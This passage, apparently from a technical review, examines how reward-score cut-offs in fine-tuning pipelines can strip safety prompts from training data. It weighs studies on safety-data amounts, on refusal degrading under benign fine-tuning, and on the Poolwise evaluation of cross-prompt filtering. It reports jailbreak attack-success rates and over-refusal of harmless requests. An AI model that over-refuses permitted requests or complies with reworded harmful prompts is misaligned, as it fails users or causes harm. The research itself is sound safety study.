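The additions helped in three of the four columns, but the Llama model's instruction following got slightly worse, and the model's average over 14 benchmarks rose only from 48.33 to 48.55. These results fit the idea that the lost categories mattered, but the differences are small enough that variation between training runs could explain some of them.

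Djuhera and colleagues report a negligible correlation between safety labels and the quality measures. But 97% of Tulu and 99% of SmolTalk carried the label "safe", so even a large quality gap between safe and other examples would produce only a small correlation. If the other examples scored a full standard deviation lower, the correlation would be about 0.17 in Tulu and 0.10 in SmolTalk. The labels also come from a classifier that detects unsafe content, so they may miss dangerous requests that the response properly refused.

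### Cut-offs in other pipelines

Meta used a global quality filter on fine-tuning data for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta first sampled 10 to 30 responses to each human-written prompt and kept the best, which preserves the mix of prompts. It later pruned the collected data, counting an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quartile or if a Llama 3 model gave it the maximum rating.

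The "or" means that responses from a low-scoring category can still be kept if they pass the second measure. In the illustration with a gap of 1 standard deviation, a top-quartile rule alone would keep about 5% of safety responses. If the second judge passed 30% of them, at least 30% would be kept. The two measures often disagreed at Meta, so the second probably kept many examples that the first would have removed. Meta also classified examples by topic and adjusted the overall mix in every round, which could correct a skew after it appeared. The data categories Meta lists are for its "helpfulness" mix and don't include safety.

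For code, Meta tried a stricter rule. An earlier version of Llama 3 could give each response one point for correctness and one for style, and the filter kept only responses with both points. Benchmark results fell, which Meta attributed mainly to the disproportionate loss of difficult prompts. Meta then revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which returned those prompts to the training data without lowering the standard. As with the hard mathematics questions, many of the rejected responses may really have been worse.

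Newer pipelines often score data with an AI judge instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers for training language models from scratch. A small judge model rated each pair from 1, for an irrelevant answer, to 5, for one that addresses the query without vague or unnecessary material. The pipeline kept pairs rated 4 or higher.

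A fixed rubric gives the ratings a shared meaning, but it can still disadvantage a category. A refusal that explains a danger doesn't address the query in the usual sense, so it might get a low rating under this rubric. FineInstructions can't show whether this happens, because Patel and colleagues used a moderation tool to remove harmful queries before they created any instructions, so most safety prompts were probably gone before the rating.

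*CuratorKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for preparing training data, lets developers set a single threshold, which is 0.7 in its example. The score is the average of a judge's ratings on up to seven qualities:

- helpfulness
- honesty
- instruction following
- truthfulness
- depth
- creativity
- coherence

The scoring criteria don't include harmlessness. Suppose a judge gives a sound refusal 1.0 for honesty, 0.5 each for helpfulness and instruction following, and 0.3 for depth. The average is 0.58, so the refusal fails. The toolkit can send failed responses for rewriting, which might keep the prompt in the dataset but could also make the refusal more detailed.

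For preference pairs, the chosen response must score above the threshold and the rejected one below it, so an offset in either direction can remove a pair. For example, a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 passes at a threshold of 0.7. It is dropped if both scores fall by 0.2, because the chosen response is then below the threshold, or if both rise by 0.2, because the rejected response is then above it.

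The effect of an absolute cut-off depends on where it falls in the distribution of scores. *Bagpiper* (2026), a paper on a model for audio tasks, kept fine-tuning examples that averaged more than 3 over five criteria. With one AI judge, this cut-off kept about 75% of the pool, and the quartiles of the scores were 3.00, 3.19 and 3.38. If a category had the same distribution shifted down by 0.19 points, only about half of its examples would pass. With another AI judge, whose middle scores were close to 4.9, the same cut-off kept everything.

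*RubricHub* (2026) describes a filter that scores each response against a list of criteria specific to its prompt. The filter divides the response's points by the maximum available for that prompt, discards responses below a threshold, and keeps the best remaining one. The criteria for a dangerous request can reward a well-explained refusal, so a safety response can score well without being as detailed as instructions for removing a wine stain. But the threshold can still remove a prompt if its criteria are harder to meet or the judge applies them more strictly.

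### A separate cut-off for each dataset

Developers can also set a separate cut-off for each source of data. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a small language model trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets to evaluate other models' responses. The developers filtered four of the largest datasets, which they expected to vary most in quality, and set a separate threshold for each. They used ArmoRM, the same reward model as in RIP's main experiment.

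The developers chose the thresholds through ablations. For each dataset, they trained models on filtered data and on random samples of the same size, such as 20,000 examples each, then compared the models' judgments with held-out human preferences and ratings. Filtering clearly improved some datasets and made less difference to others. They used these results to decide which filtered datasets to include.

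Separate cut-offs prevent a dataset from losing examples merely because ArmoRM scores the whole dataset lower than the others. If the 900 ordinary requests and 100 safety prompts in the running example came from separate datasets, a developer could keep the top 30% of each, leaving 270 ordinary requests and 30 safety prompts. The ablations also test whether high scores identify useful data within a given dataset, which can't be determined from average scores.

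The approach requires extra training runs for every dataset and threshold. It also uses a single cut-off within each dataset. If a general chat dataset contains a few safety prompts among thousands of ordinary ones, a threshold tuned on the whole dataset could remove the safety prompts, and the average result of the ablation would barely change.

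## Does a training set with few safety prompts produce a less safe model?

It can, if very few are left. In one set of experiments with about 20,000 ordinary examples, models trained with 500 added safety examples were about as harmless as those trained with 1,000. Models trained with 150 scored more than twice as high on a measure of harm. But no published study appears to have followed the whole process, from a reward cut-off to the behavior of the trained model.

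### What has been tested

The argument that a cut-off makes a model less safe has three steps:

1. The filter removes most of the safety prompts.
2. Developers fine-tune the model on the data that remains.
3. The model then helps with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused or redirected.

RIP shows that a filter can remove almost all the safety prompts, but Yu and colleagues didn't test the safety of the model they trained on the remaining prompts. Other researchers have varied the amount of safety data and measured the resulting behavior, but they set the amounts by hand rather than with a reward filter.

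Ouyang and colleagues didn't test their claim that rejection sampling with uneven scores makes a model less harmless. They trained their language models on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and SHP, which they hadn't filtered with those scores. They also checked their reward models for social stereotypes, but this tested the scores rather than how a trained language model behaves.

### How many safety examples are enough?

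In an early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a model with no earlier safety training, on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests. In a manual review of responses to 50 malicious instructions, the model trained without safety examples gave 44 unsafe responses. Harm began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

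Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated this design with Llama 2 7B and smaller steps. They drew safety examples at random from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. A separate model rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful the responses to 700 harmful prompts were. The researchers also measured attack success, the percentage of responses that are unsafe when harmful prompts are reworded to get around a model's safeguards.

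The table's last column matches each amount to a filter from the two-category illustration, where safety prompts start at 10% of the pool and the filter keeps 30%.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Share of training data | Harm score | Attack success | Filter that leaves a similar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% | none |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% | gap of 2 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% | gap of 1, after best-of-16 |
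| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% | gap of 1, after best-of-4 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% | gap of 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% | gap of 0.5 |

If these results carried over, a gap of 1 standard deviation would do little damage by itself, even though it cuts the safety share by three quarters. Taking the best of 16 responses before the cut would more than double the harm score. A filter as severe as RIP's would leave about eight safety examples in 20,000, which is close to none.

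Studies differ widely on how much safety data a model needs, and there is no general threshold below which a filtered dataset becomes dangerous. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) puts the minimum for the best safety results at about 60,000 examples, or about 13,000 well-chosen ones. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), 700 selected examples reduced attack success about as much as the full set of 40,000 they came from.

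Adding more safety data doesn't always help. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 30% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A share of 10% was enough to keep harmful responses low. When they raised it to 30% for a Llama 3 model that was also learning school mathematics, harmful responses on one test set rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that the extra data adds noise, but they didn't test this explanation.

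### Does the number or the share matter?

The table's comparison uses the share of safety examples, which could mislead for a smaller dataset. In the running example, a gap of 1 leaves 58 safety responses among 2,400. That share matches the row with 500 safety examples and a harm score of 0.64, but the count of 58 is closer to the row with 50 examples and a score of 2.16.

Pham and colleagues trained in batches of 128 examples. With safety examples making up 2.4% of either dataset, an average batch contains about three of them. But one pass takes about 160 batches for the dataset of 20,500 examples and about 19 for the dataset of 2,400. The model therefore trains on far fewer safety prompts with the smaller dataset, which also covers fewer kinds of harm.

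The share of safety examples also matters. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the number of safety examples at 4,000 and raised the number of general examples from 4,000 to 20,000. Safety improved less as the general data grew. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 40% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. Training on the 4,000 safety examples alone reduced this to 0.05%, but training on them together with 12,000 general examples reduced it only to 16%.

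Part of that difference reflects excessive refusal, because the models trained only on safety data also often refused harmless requests. The safety shares in this experiment also ranged from 17% to 50%, far above what a skewed filter would leave. An experiment would have to vary the number and share of safety prompts independently, at shares of 1% or 2%, to separate their effects in that range.

### Which safety examples survive

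A reward filter also affects which safety examples remain, and this can matter more than how many remain. *DataRx* (2026) describes experiments that mixed one safety example into every 100 examples of an ordinary task, such as mathematics or translation. The safety examples came from the public datasets BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows attack success, averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

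| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| Random, from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| Longest responses, from Aegis | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| Chosen by the DataRx method, from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made both models much less safe than no safety data did. *DataRx* attributes this to noisy examples. Fang and colleagues found the same effect with BeaverTails on three of their four models.

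Selecting the longest responses turned a helpful dataset into a harmful one. This is probably because refusals tend to be short, so the longest responses to harmful prompts include more that comply. The length condition in RIP also favors longer responses. A reward cut-off that favors detail could likewise leave the safety prompts it keeps with more responses that comply.

Pham and colleagues compared four kinds of example (refusals and safe answers, each for harmful and harmless requests) by adding 50 of one kind at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. If a reward model scores refusals low, the cut-off would therefore remove the most useful safety examples first.

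Fang and colleagues tested something close to a quality filter. They had each model write and answer its own safety prompts, and used a second model to detect unsafe answers. They then either discarded the prompts with unsafe answers or replaced those answers with safe ones. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks with 10% safety data, Llama 3 gave harmful responses 4.99% of the time when they had discarded the prompts, and 0.58% when they had replaced the answers. With no safety data, the rate was 6.28%.

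Discarding those prompts therefore lost most of the benefit, even though the amount of safety data stayed the same. An absolute cut-off also discards a safety prompt when the current model answers it badly on every attempt. The effect depended on the model, though. For OLMo 2, which was already much safer, the two methods gave 0.55% and 0.50%.

### Fine-tuning without any safety data

A filter that removes all safety prompts leaves only harmless data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how such data affects refusals in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They started with eight chat models that already refused most harmful requests and made 138 fine-tuned versions using five ordinary datasets, with only 1,600 examples for most versions. Harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that the model answers with the requested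 help) rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138.

The kind of data made a large difference. In most versions, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation. With this method, training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 versions of the seven main models. Two other sets of general instructions did so in 18 and 15 of 21 versions. School mathematics and medical questions mostly had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before this training. It complied with 34% to 59% after training on general instructions and at most 1.4% after training on mathematics or medical questions. When the researchers trained all the weights on general instructions, compliance reached 84% in one version.

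The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal state and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests as well in all 138 fine-tuned models as it had in the originals. Just before the response began, however, the internal states for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side, and the shift was largest in the models that complied most. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar account, in which training without examples of refusal disrupts the part of the model that turns this distinction into a refusal, which would make safety easy both to lose and to restore.

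A filtered pool of ordinary requests is more like Alpaca than a set of mathematics problems, so these results are a reason for concern. But they may overstate the risk for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Alpaca's responses came from a different model, and learning to imitate them changes a model's style as well as its knowledge. Training a model on its own responses should change its behavior less, though Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

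### Reasons the damage may be small

A model may keep its earlier safety training when it is fine-tuned on other data. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on five ordinary tasks with no safety data, and it gave harmful responses 0.95% of the time. Mixing in 10% of its original safety data lowered this to 0.60%. Pham and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3 after adding 50 random safety examples to the training data. The version that Meta had already trained as an assistant had a harm score of 1.28, compared with 2.09 for the version without that training. Developers often start rejection sampling from a model that already has some safety training, so the effect of losing safety prompts is probably smaller than in the earlier table.

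Later training can also restore safety. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA weights for Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 safety examples and no general data. The model's unsafe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.43 to 7.31. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes repairing models with a single well-chosen safety example, even after fine-tuning on harmful data. But a later stage helps only if its data includes safety prompts, and a developer who applies the same reward cut-off at every stage could remove them each time.

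Removing some refusals from the training set can improve a model, because too many cause over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests. When Bianchi and colleagues included 2,000 safety examples in the training data, their model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Those examples made up 9% of the training data, close to the 10% in the unfiltered pool of the running example.

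Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured both sides of this trade-off in Arabic-capable models. They tested four of them with refusals as 30% and as 5% of the training data:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, 30% → 5% | Harmless prompts refused, 30% → 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.7% → 92.4% | 28.1% → 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.5% → 93.5% | 35.9% → 26.1% |
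| Qwen2.5 3B | 96.3% → 92.0% | 35.3% → 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.0% → 92.0% | 30.6% → 18.8% |

With the smaller share of refusals, the rate of correct refusals fell by 2 to 4 points and the rate of unnecessary ones by 10 to 13 points. Zbib and colleagues warn that the runs also differed in how much training the models received, so the share may not explain the whole difference. Correct refusals fell further in a fifth model, Fanar, which went from refusing 88.2% of harmful prompts to 79.0% when its share of refusals was cut from 25% to 5%.

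Over-refusal also depends on the rest of the data and on how the responses are worded. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, describes a version in which over-refusal nearly doubled after the developers added safety examples and the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Restoring that share by adding general data fixed most of the problem. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2025), models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on explicit refusals, with either 256 or 2,048 safety examples. Removing safety prompts with a reward cut-off is therefore a crude way to reduce over-refusal.

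### The missing experiment

To test the whole process, researchers could filter one pool in different ways, train the same model on each result, and compare the models' safety. Suppose the pool has 70,000 prompts with one response each, 10% of them safety prompts, and a gap of 1 standard deviation. Each training set would contain 21,000 examples:

- **Global cut:** the top 30% of the whole pool, including about 510 safety examples.
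- **Separate cuts:** the top 30% of each category, including 2,100 safety examples.
- **Global cut with random safety examples:** the same ordinary examples as in the global cut, with 510 safety examples drawn at random from the pool.

Comparing the global cut with separate cuts would show the total effect of the skew. The set with randomly chosen safety examples would show whether the damage comes from the number of safety examples or from which ones the filter keeps. Before training, the researchers should also label the surviving safety responses as refusals, safe answers or harmful answers.

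Results from Pham and colleagues suggest that 510 safety examples might be enough to hide any difference. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with best-of-16 applied before the cut, which would leave about 170 safety examples in the global set. They should start from a model that already has safety training, sample the responses from it, and run several rounds, because developers use the method this way.

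*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a suitable test. It measures refusals on 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, so a model can't look safe by refusing everything. It repeats the training with five random seeds and gives every method the same data within each seed. An AI judge from another model family labels the responses, because searching for stock phrases misses some refusals. The judge should also label harmful compliance, since a response that isn't a refusal can still be safe.

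Repeated runs are essential. Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance varied by up to 26 points between versions of one model that differed only in their random seed. Yet according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run such experiments only once, with a single configuration.

The researchers should also use more than one set of harmful prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after training on school mathematics, became safer according to one benchmark and less safe according to another. Finally, the researchers should test each model again after a normal later stage of safety training. If the difference between the global and separate cuts disappeared after that stage, the skew would matter mainly to developers who release or deploy a model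 without it.

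## Are score differences between prompts errors or real differences in quality?

Score differences between prompts reflect both errors and real differences in quality, and on general requests the real differences seem to matter more for choosing data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the differences between prompts' average scores for six reward models and two AI judges, and all eight then selected less helpful responses. But their tests had no safety category, so the results can't show whether low scores on safety prompts reflect poor responses.

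### Why filter across prompts at all?

Some prompts can't supply a good training example, either because they are too unclear to answer or because the current model fails on every attempt. Best-of-n still keeps one response to each of these prompts. Dataset builders also discard some prompts themselves. For example, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, dropped about 20% of their candidate prompts as unsatisfactory.

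Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled six responses to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test that uses a program to check whether language models follow explicit instructions. All six responses passed the strict check on 218 prompts, and all six failed on 54. So on half of the prompts, the choice among the six can't affect whether the kept response passes. Keeping the best of six for every prompt would also make 10% of the training set failures. A cross-prompt filter could drop those 54 prompts and take a second correct response from others, which is why Dong and colleagues expected a global ranking to use samples more efficiently.

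This works only if the prompts with low scores are the ones with poor responses.

### Quality and artefact

Write m(x) for the average score of the responses to prompt x. It has two parts:

m(x) = q(x) + a(x).

Here q(x) is the average real quality of the responses, in the reward model's units. The artefact a(x) is everything else that affects the average score, including any arbitrary per-prompt offset.

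In the earlier example, the two responses about the wine stain average 1.5 and the two responses to a safety prompt average −3.5, a gap of 5 points. The whole gap is an artefact if the safety responses are just as good, and none of it is if they are worse by the equivalent of 5 points. A quality gap of 2 and an artefact of 3 would also produce the same scores. You can add any amount to q(x) and subtract it from a(x) without changing any score, so scores alone can't separate quality from artefact.

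In *InfAlign* (2024), a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 differed from prompt to prompt, so the same score can put a response near the top for one prompt and in the middle for another. That might be an error in the reward model's scores, but it would also happen if the language model answered some prompts better than others.

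One way to separate errors from real differences in quality is to make an assumption about how the error behaves. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) splits each score into an underlying reward and a bias that depends on a measurable characteristic, such as length, and assumes that the bias changes slowly as the characteristic changes. This is plausible for length, but a prompt either belongs to the safety category or doesn't, so there is no gradual scale along which to compare scores. The alternative is to get an outside judgement of quality.

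### How Poolwise measures a filter

Poolwise, the protocol that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski propose, judges a reward model by the quality of the data it selects. It needs a pool of scored responses and a separate quality label for each one, such as a human rating. It keeps the K responses with the highest scores, whatever their prompts, and calculates their average label:

U = (1/K) Σ uᵢ, summed over the kept responses.

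It reports separately how well the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt.

The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each. One person rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, without comparing it with the others. The filter keeps 30% of the pool, or 454 of 1,512 responses. Random selection gives an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings gives 3.73. The six reward models selected sets that averaged 3.20 to 3.33, which is 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

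Three of the six models learned from comparisons and three from ratings. The training objective leaves the offset undetermined only for the models trained on comparisons, but they too did much better than chance.

### Removing the differences between prompts

Reference centering subtracts from each score the mean score of separately sampled responses to the same prompt. With m reference responses z₁ to zₘ, the centered score is

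r(x, y) − (1/m) Σ r(x, zₖ).

Centering removes an offset because the offset raises the response's score and the references' scores equally. It also removes much of the real difference in quality between prompts. If a prompt is hard, the references will probably be poor too, and a poor response that slightly beats them will get a good centered score.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 12 references per prompt, six from each of two small language models. Centering kept the order of responses within every prompt, so best-of-n would have made the same choices. But it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, and the new ones were less helpful:

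| Reward model | Trained on | Share replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM 8B | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
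| ArmoRM 8B | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA 7B | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced times the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. All six 95% confidence intervals lie below zero, and the loss appeared at every retention rate from 10% to 70%.

Centering moved places from prompts with good responses to prompts with bad ones. The top third of prompts by response rating lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places, and the bottom third gained 28 to 91.

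Two of the models, ArmoRM and DPA, were trained on HelpSteer ratings, so they might have learned which HelpSteer prompts get good responses. This can't explain the overall result, because these two models lost the least from centering. Centering also lowered the average rating of the responses selected by two closed models acting as judges, by 0.10 points from 3.23 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.22 points from 3.26 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

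Suppose you kept each reward model's ranking within every prompt, but used the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. The average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the remaining ranking mistakes within prompts would add only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures are optimistic because each rating came from one person, whose errors the calculation treats as real quality. Still, they suggest that improving how a reward model compares responses between prompts would help cross-prompt selection much more than improving how it ranks them within prompts.

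The prompt-level part of a score is informative by itself. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected responses using only that part, the average rating was 3.02 to 3.15. For both Skywork models, this was better than using only the centered score.

Centering also did harm on two other kinds of data:

- **News summaries:** On 500 articles with eight summaries each, it reduced the share of key facts that the selected summaries covered for five of the six reward models, by up to 5 percentage points. For ArmoRM it made almost no difference.
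- **Instruction following:** On IFEval, it reduced the share of selected responses that passed the strict check by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six.

Scores may still contain some artefact despite these results. Centering removes quality and artefact together, so a loss shows only that the quality it removed mattered more to the selection than the artefact did. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean, choosing the best fraction on half of the prompts. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 0.1. Weighting the prompt's average and the response's lead over it separately changed the average rating by at most 0.02 points compared with raw scores.

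The size of the loss also depends on where the references come from, and no set of references measures the artefact alone. With six references from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

### Teaching a reward model the right averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then tested whether training can improve the comparison between prompts. As shown earlier, the squared-error loss on ratings has one part for the spacing of responses within a prompt and another for the prompt's average. They trained three versions of the same small reward model:

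- **Correct averages:** the usual loss, which pulls each prompt's average score toward its average rating.
- **Permuted averages:** the same loss, but with the average ratings shuffled among prompts.
- **No averages:** only the part of the loss for spacing within prompts.

The versions shared their starting weights, training data, settings and random seeds. The training data came from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, and the test used another 1,123. The table shows averages over five seeds.

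| Model size | Training target | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct averages | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| 1.7B | Permuted averages | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| 1.7B | No averages | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| 0.6B | Correct averages | 73.4% | 3.30 |
| 0.6B | Permuted averages | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| 0.6B | No averages | 74.2% | 3.20 |

Random selection would give 2.85. At both sizes and for every seed, the version that ranked responses within prompts most accurately selected a worse set than the version with correct averages. A developer who chose among these models by accuracy on same-prompt pairs, which is what most benchmarks measure, would choose the wrong one for a cross-prompt filter.

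A second experiment included Bradley-Terry training, with 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 for training and the 378 HelpSteer prompts for testing. At 1.7B, the set selected by the model trained with correct averages had a rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. When each model picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was only 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the Bradley-Terry model's disadvantage therefore came from comparing responses across prompts. This comparison is less controlled than the first because each loss had its own training settings.

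The Bradley-Terry model still beat random selection by 0.21 points. Its scores carried some information about which prompts had better responses, even though its loss did not determine the offsets. The released reward models trained on comparisons did even better, perhaps because they are larger and had more training data.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* reports that comparisons between responses to different prompts trained better reward models than same-prompt comparisons on the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets. The benefit was clear when the responses to each prompt were very similar. However, these experiments used an existing reward model's scores as the standard of quality, so any artefacts in those scores would have counted as quality.

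### Do scores vary more between prompts than they should?

If σ_b² is the variance of prompts' average scores and σ_w² is the variance of scores around those averages, the between-prompt share is

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

The share of score variance that comes from differences between prompt averages is 0 if every prompt has the same average and 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score. You can also calculate it for human ratings to get a rough idea of how much quality differs between prompts.

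| Source of scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true share is about zero.

Reward models appear to exaggerate the differences between prompts, but part of the gap between their scores and human ratings comes from errors in the ratings. On HelpSteer, raters' random errors add variation within each prompt, which lowers the share of variance in human ratings that lies between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski corrected for this, that share rose to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable they assumed the raters to be. The upper end of that range overlaps with the reward models' shares.

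Random error can't explain the HelpSteer2 figure, because correcting a share of zero for error still gives zero, but the way people rated the responses might. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other, so that a clearly better response would get a clearly higher rating. This encourages raters to score the pair further apart, which could hide that both responses are good or both are poor. The two responses also came from different sources, such as a weaker and a stronger language model, whereas a single model wrote all of HelpSteer's responses. Both features would lower the human share, and the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

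This weakens a claim in the same paper. Wang and colleagues argue that if a reward model learned from ratings, a response that scores 4 is better than a response to another prompt that scores 2, but that this isn't necessarily true if the model learned from comparisons. The claim about ratings holds only if the ratings themselves are comparable across prompts.

A better test is whether prompts with higher average scores also have higher average ratings. On HelpSteer, the correlation was 0.40 to 0.58 across the six reward models. When the scores came from half of each prompt's responses and the ratings from the other half, the correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models captured a good part of the differences between prompts that the ratings could measure.

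The reward models did much worse on Reddit, where posts served as prompts, comments as responses and votes as ratings. The split-half correlation was 0.00 to 0.09, compared with 0.54 for the votes themselves. Votes also depend on how many people see a post, which isn't in a reward model's input, so this result is weak evidence of an artefact.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that scores can cluster by prompt without reflecting quality. The researchers replaced every HelpSteer prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the original responses again. The six reward models' between-prompt shares were still 0.47 to 0.79, but the correlation with human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Responses to one prompt share a subject and style, which apparently makes their scores similar even when the reward model isn't given the original prompt.

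Reward models also give lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although human ratings hardly differ. When the researchers included HelpSteer2's multi-turn conversations, the gap in reward scores grew to between 0.21 and 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for human ratings.

A high between-prompt share therefore doesn't show that a reward model is bad at cross-prompt selection. In a comparison of nine reward models and judges, neither the one with the lowest share nor the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected the most helpful set.

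### The same cut-off on another dataset

Even if score differences between prompts are useful within one dataset, a fixed score may not mean the same thing in another. For five of the six reward models, the cut-off that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. For the sixth, it kept about 32%.

Human raters found the responses in HelpSteer2 only slightly more helpful than those in HelpSteer, with average ratings of 2.87 and 2.79. But HelpSteer2's responses are three times as long on average, at 1,493 characters instead of 497, and its prompts are much shorter. Either difference could have raised the scores. HelpSteer2's raters may also have had higher standards, since they were judging responses from stronger language models.

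The looser filter let in more bad responses. On the half of HelpSteer used to set the cut-off, 0.4% to 3.1% of kept responses had a rating below 2. On HelpSteer2, that proportion was 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher. A developer who moves a cut-off to a new dataset should therefore check both what share of responses it keeps and how good they are.

### Does the better-rated data train a better model?

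The benefit for a trained model is still unproven. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool by raw scores and then separately by centered scores, keeping 30% each time. Only about 46% of the responses in each set were also in the other. They then used direct preference optimization to train a 1.7B model on each set, with 2,449 pairs per set.

AI judges preferred the trained models' responses to the original model's only 50% to 51% of the time, and they had no preference between the two trained models. The filters may still differ in quality, because if training barely improved on the original model, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in the data. In one version of the experiment, the judges also contradicted themselves on most prompts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses.

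### What this leaves open about safety prompts

Poolwise measures the average quality of the selected data, which can rise while a whole category disappears. Its main dataset has eight types of task:

- open question answering
- answering questions about a supplied text
- generating text
- brainstorming
- rewriting
- summarization
- classification
- extracting information

None of them is about safety. The other two tests measure coverage of key facts and compliance with instructions.

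Losing safety prompts could also raise the average rating. In HelpSteer, a response gets 0 if it completely misses what the user wanted and 4 if it is fully in line with the request. A rater who applied this scale literally would give a correct refusal a low rating. Suppose the filter in the running example keeps 2,400 responses, and raters give each good ordinary response 3.3 and each good refusal 1. With 240 refusals, the average is 3.07. If a gap of 1 standard deviation reduces the refusals to 58 and ordinary responses take their places, the average rises to 3.24, which would make the filter appear to have improved. If raters gave good refusals 3.3 as well, the average would stay the same despite the loss.

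The centering results are also compatible with a large artefact on safety prompts. If differences in average scores reflected quality for 90% of the prompts and artefact for the other 10%, centering would help the 10% but harm the rest, so the overall average could still fall, as it did in the experiments.

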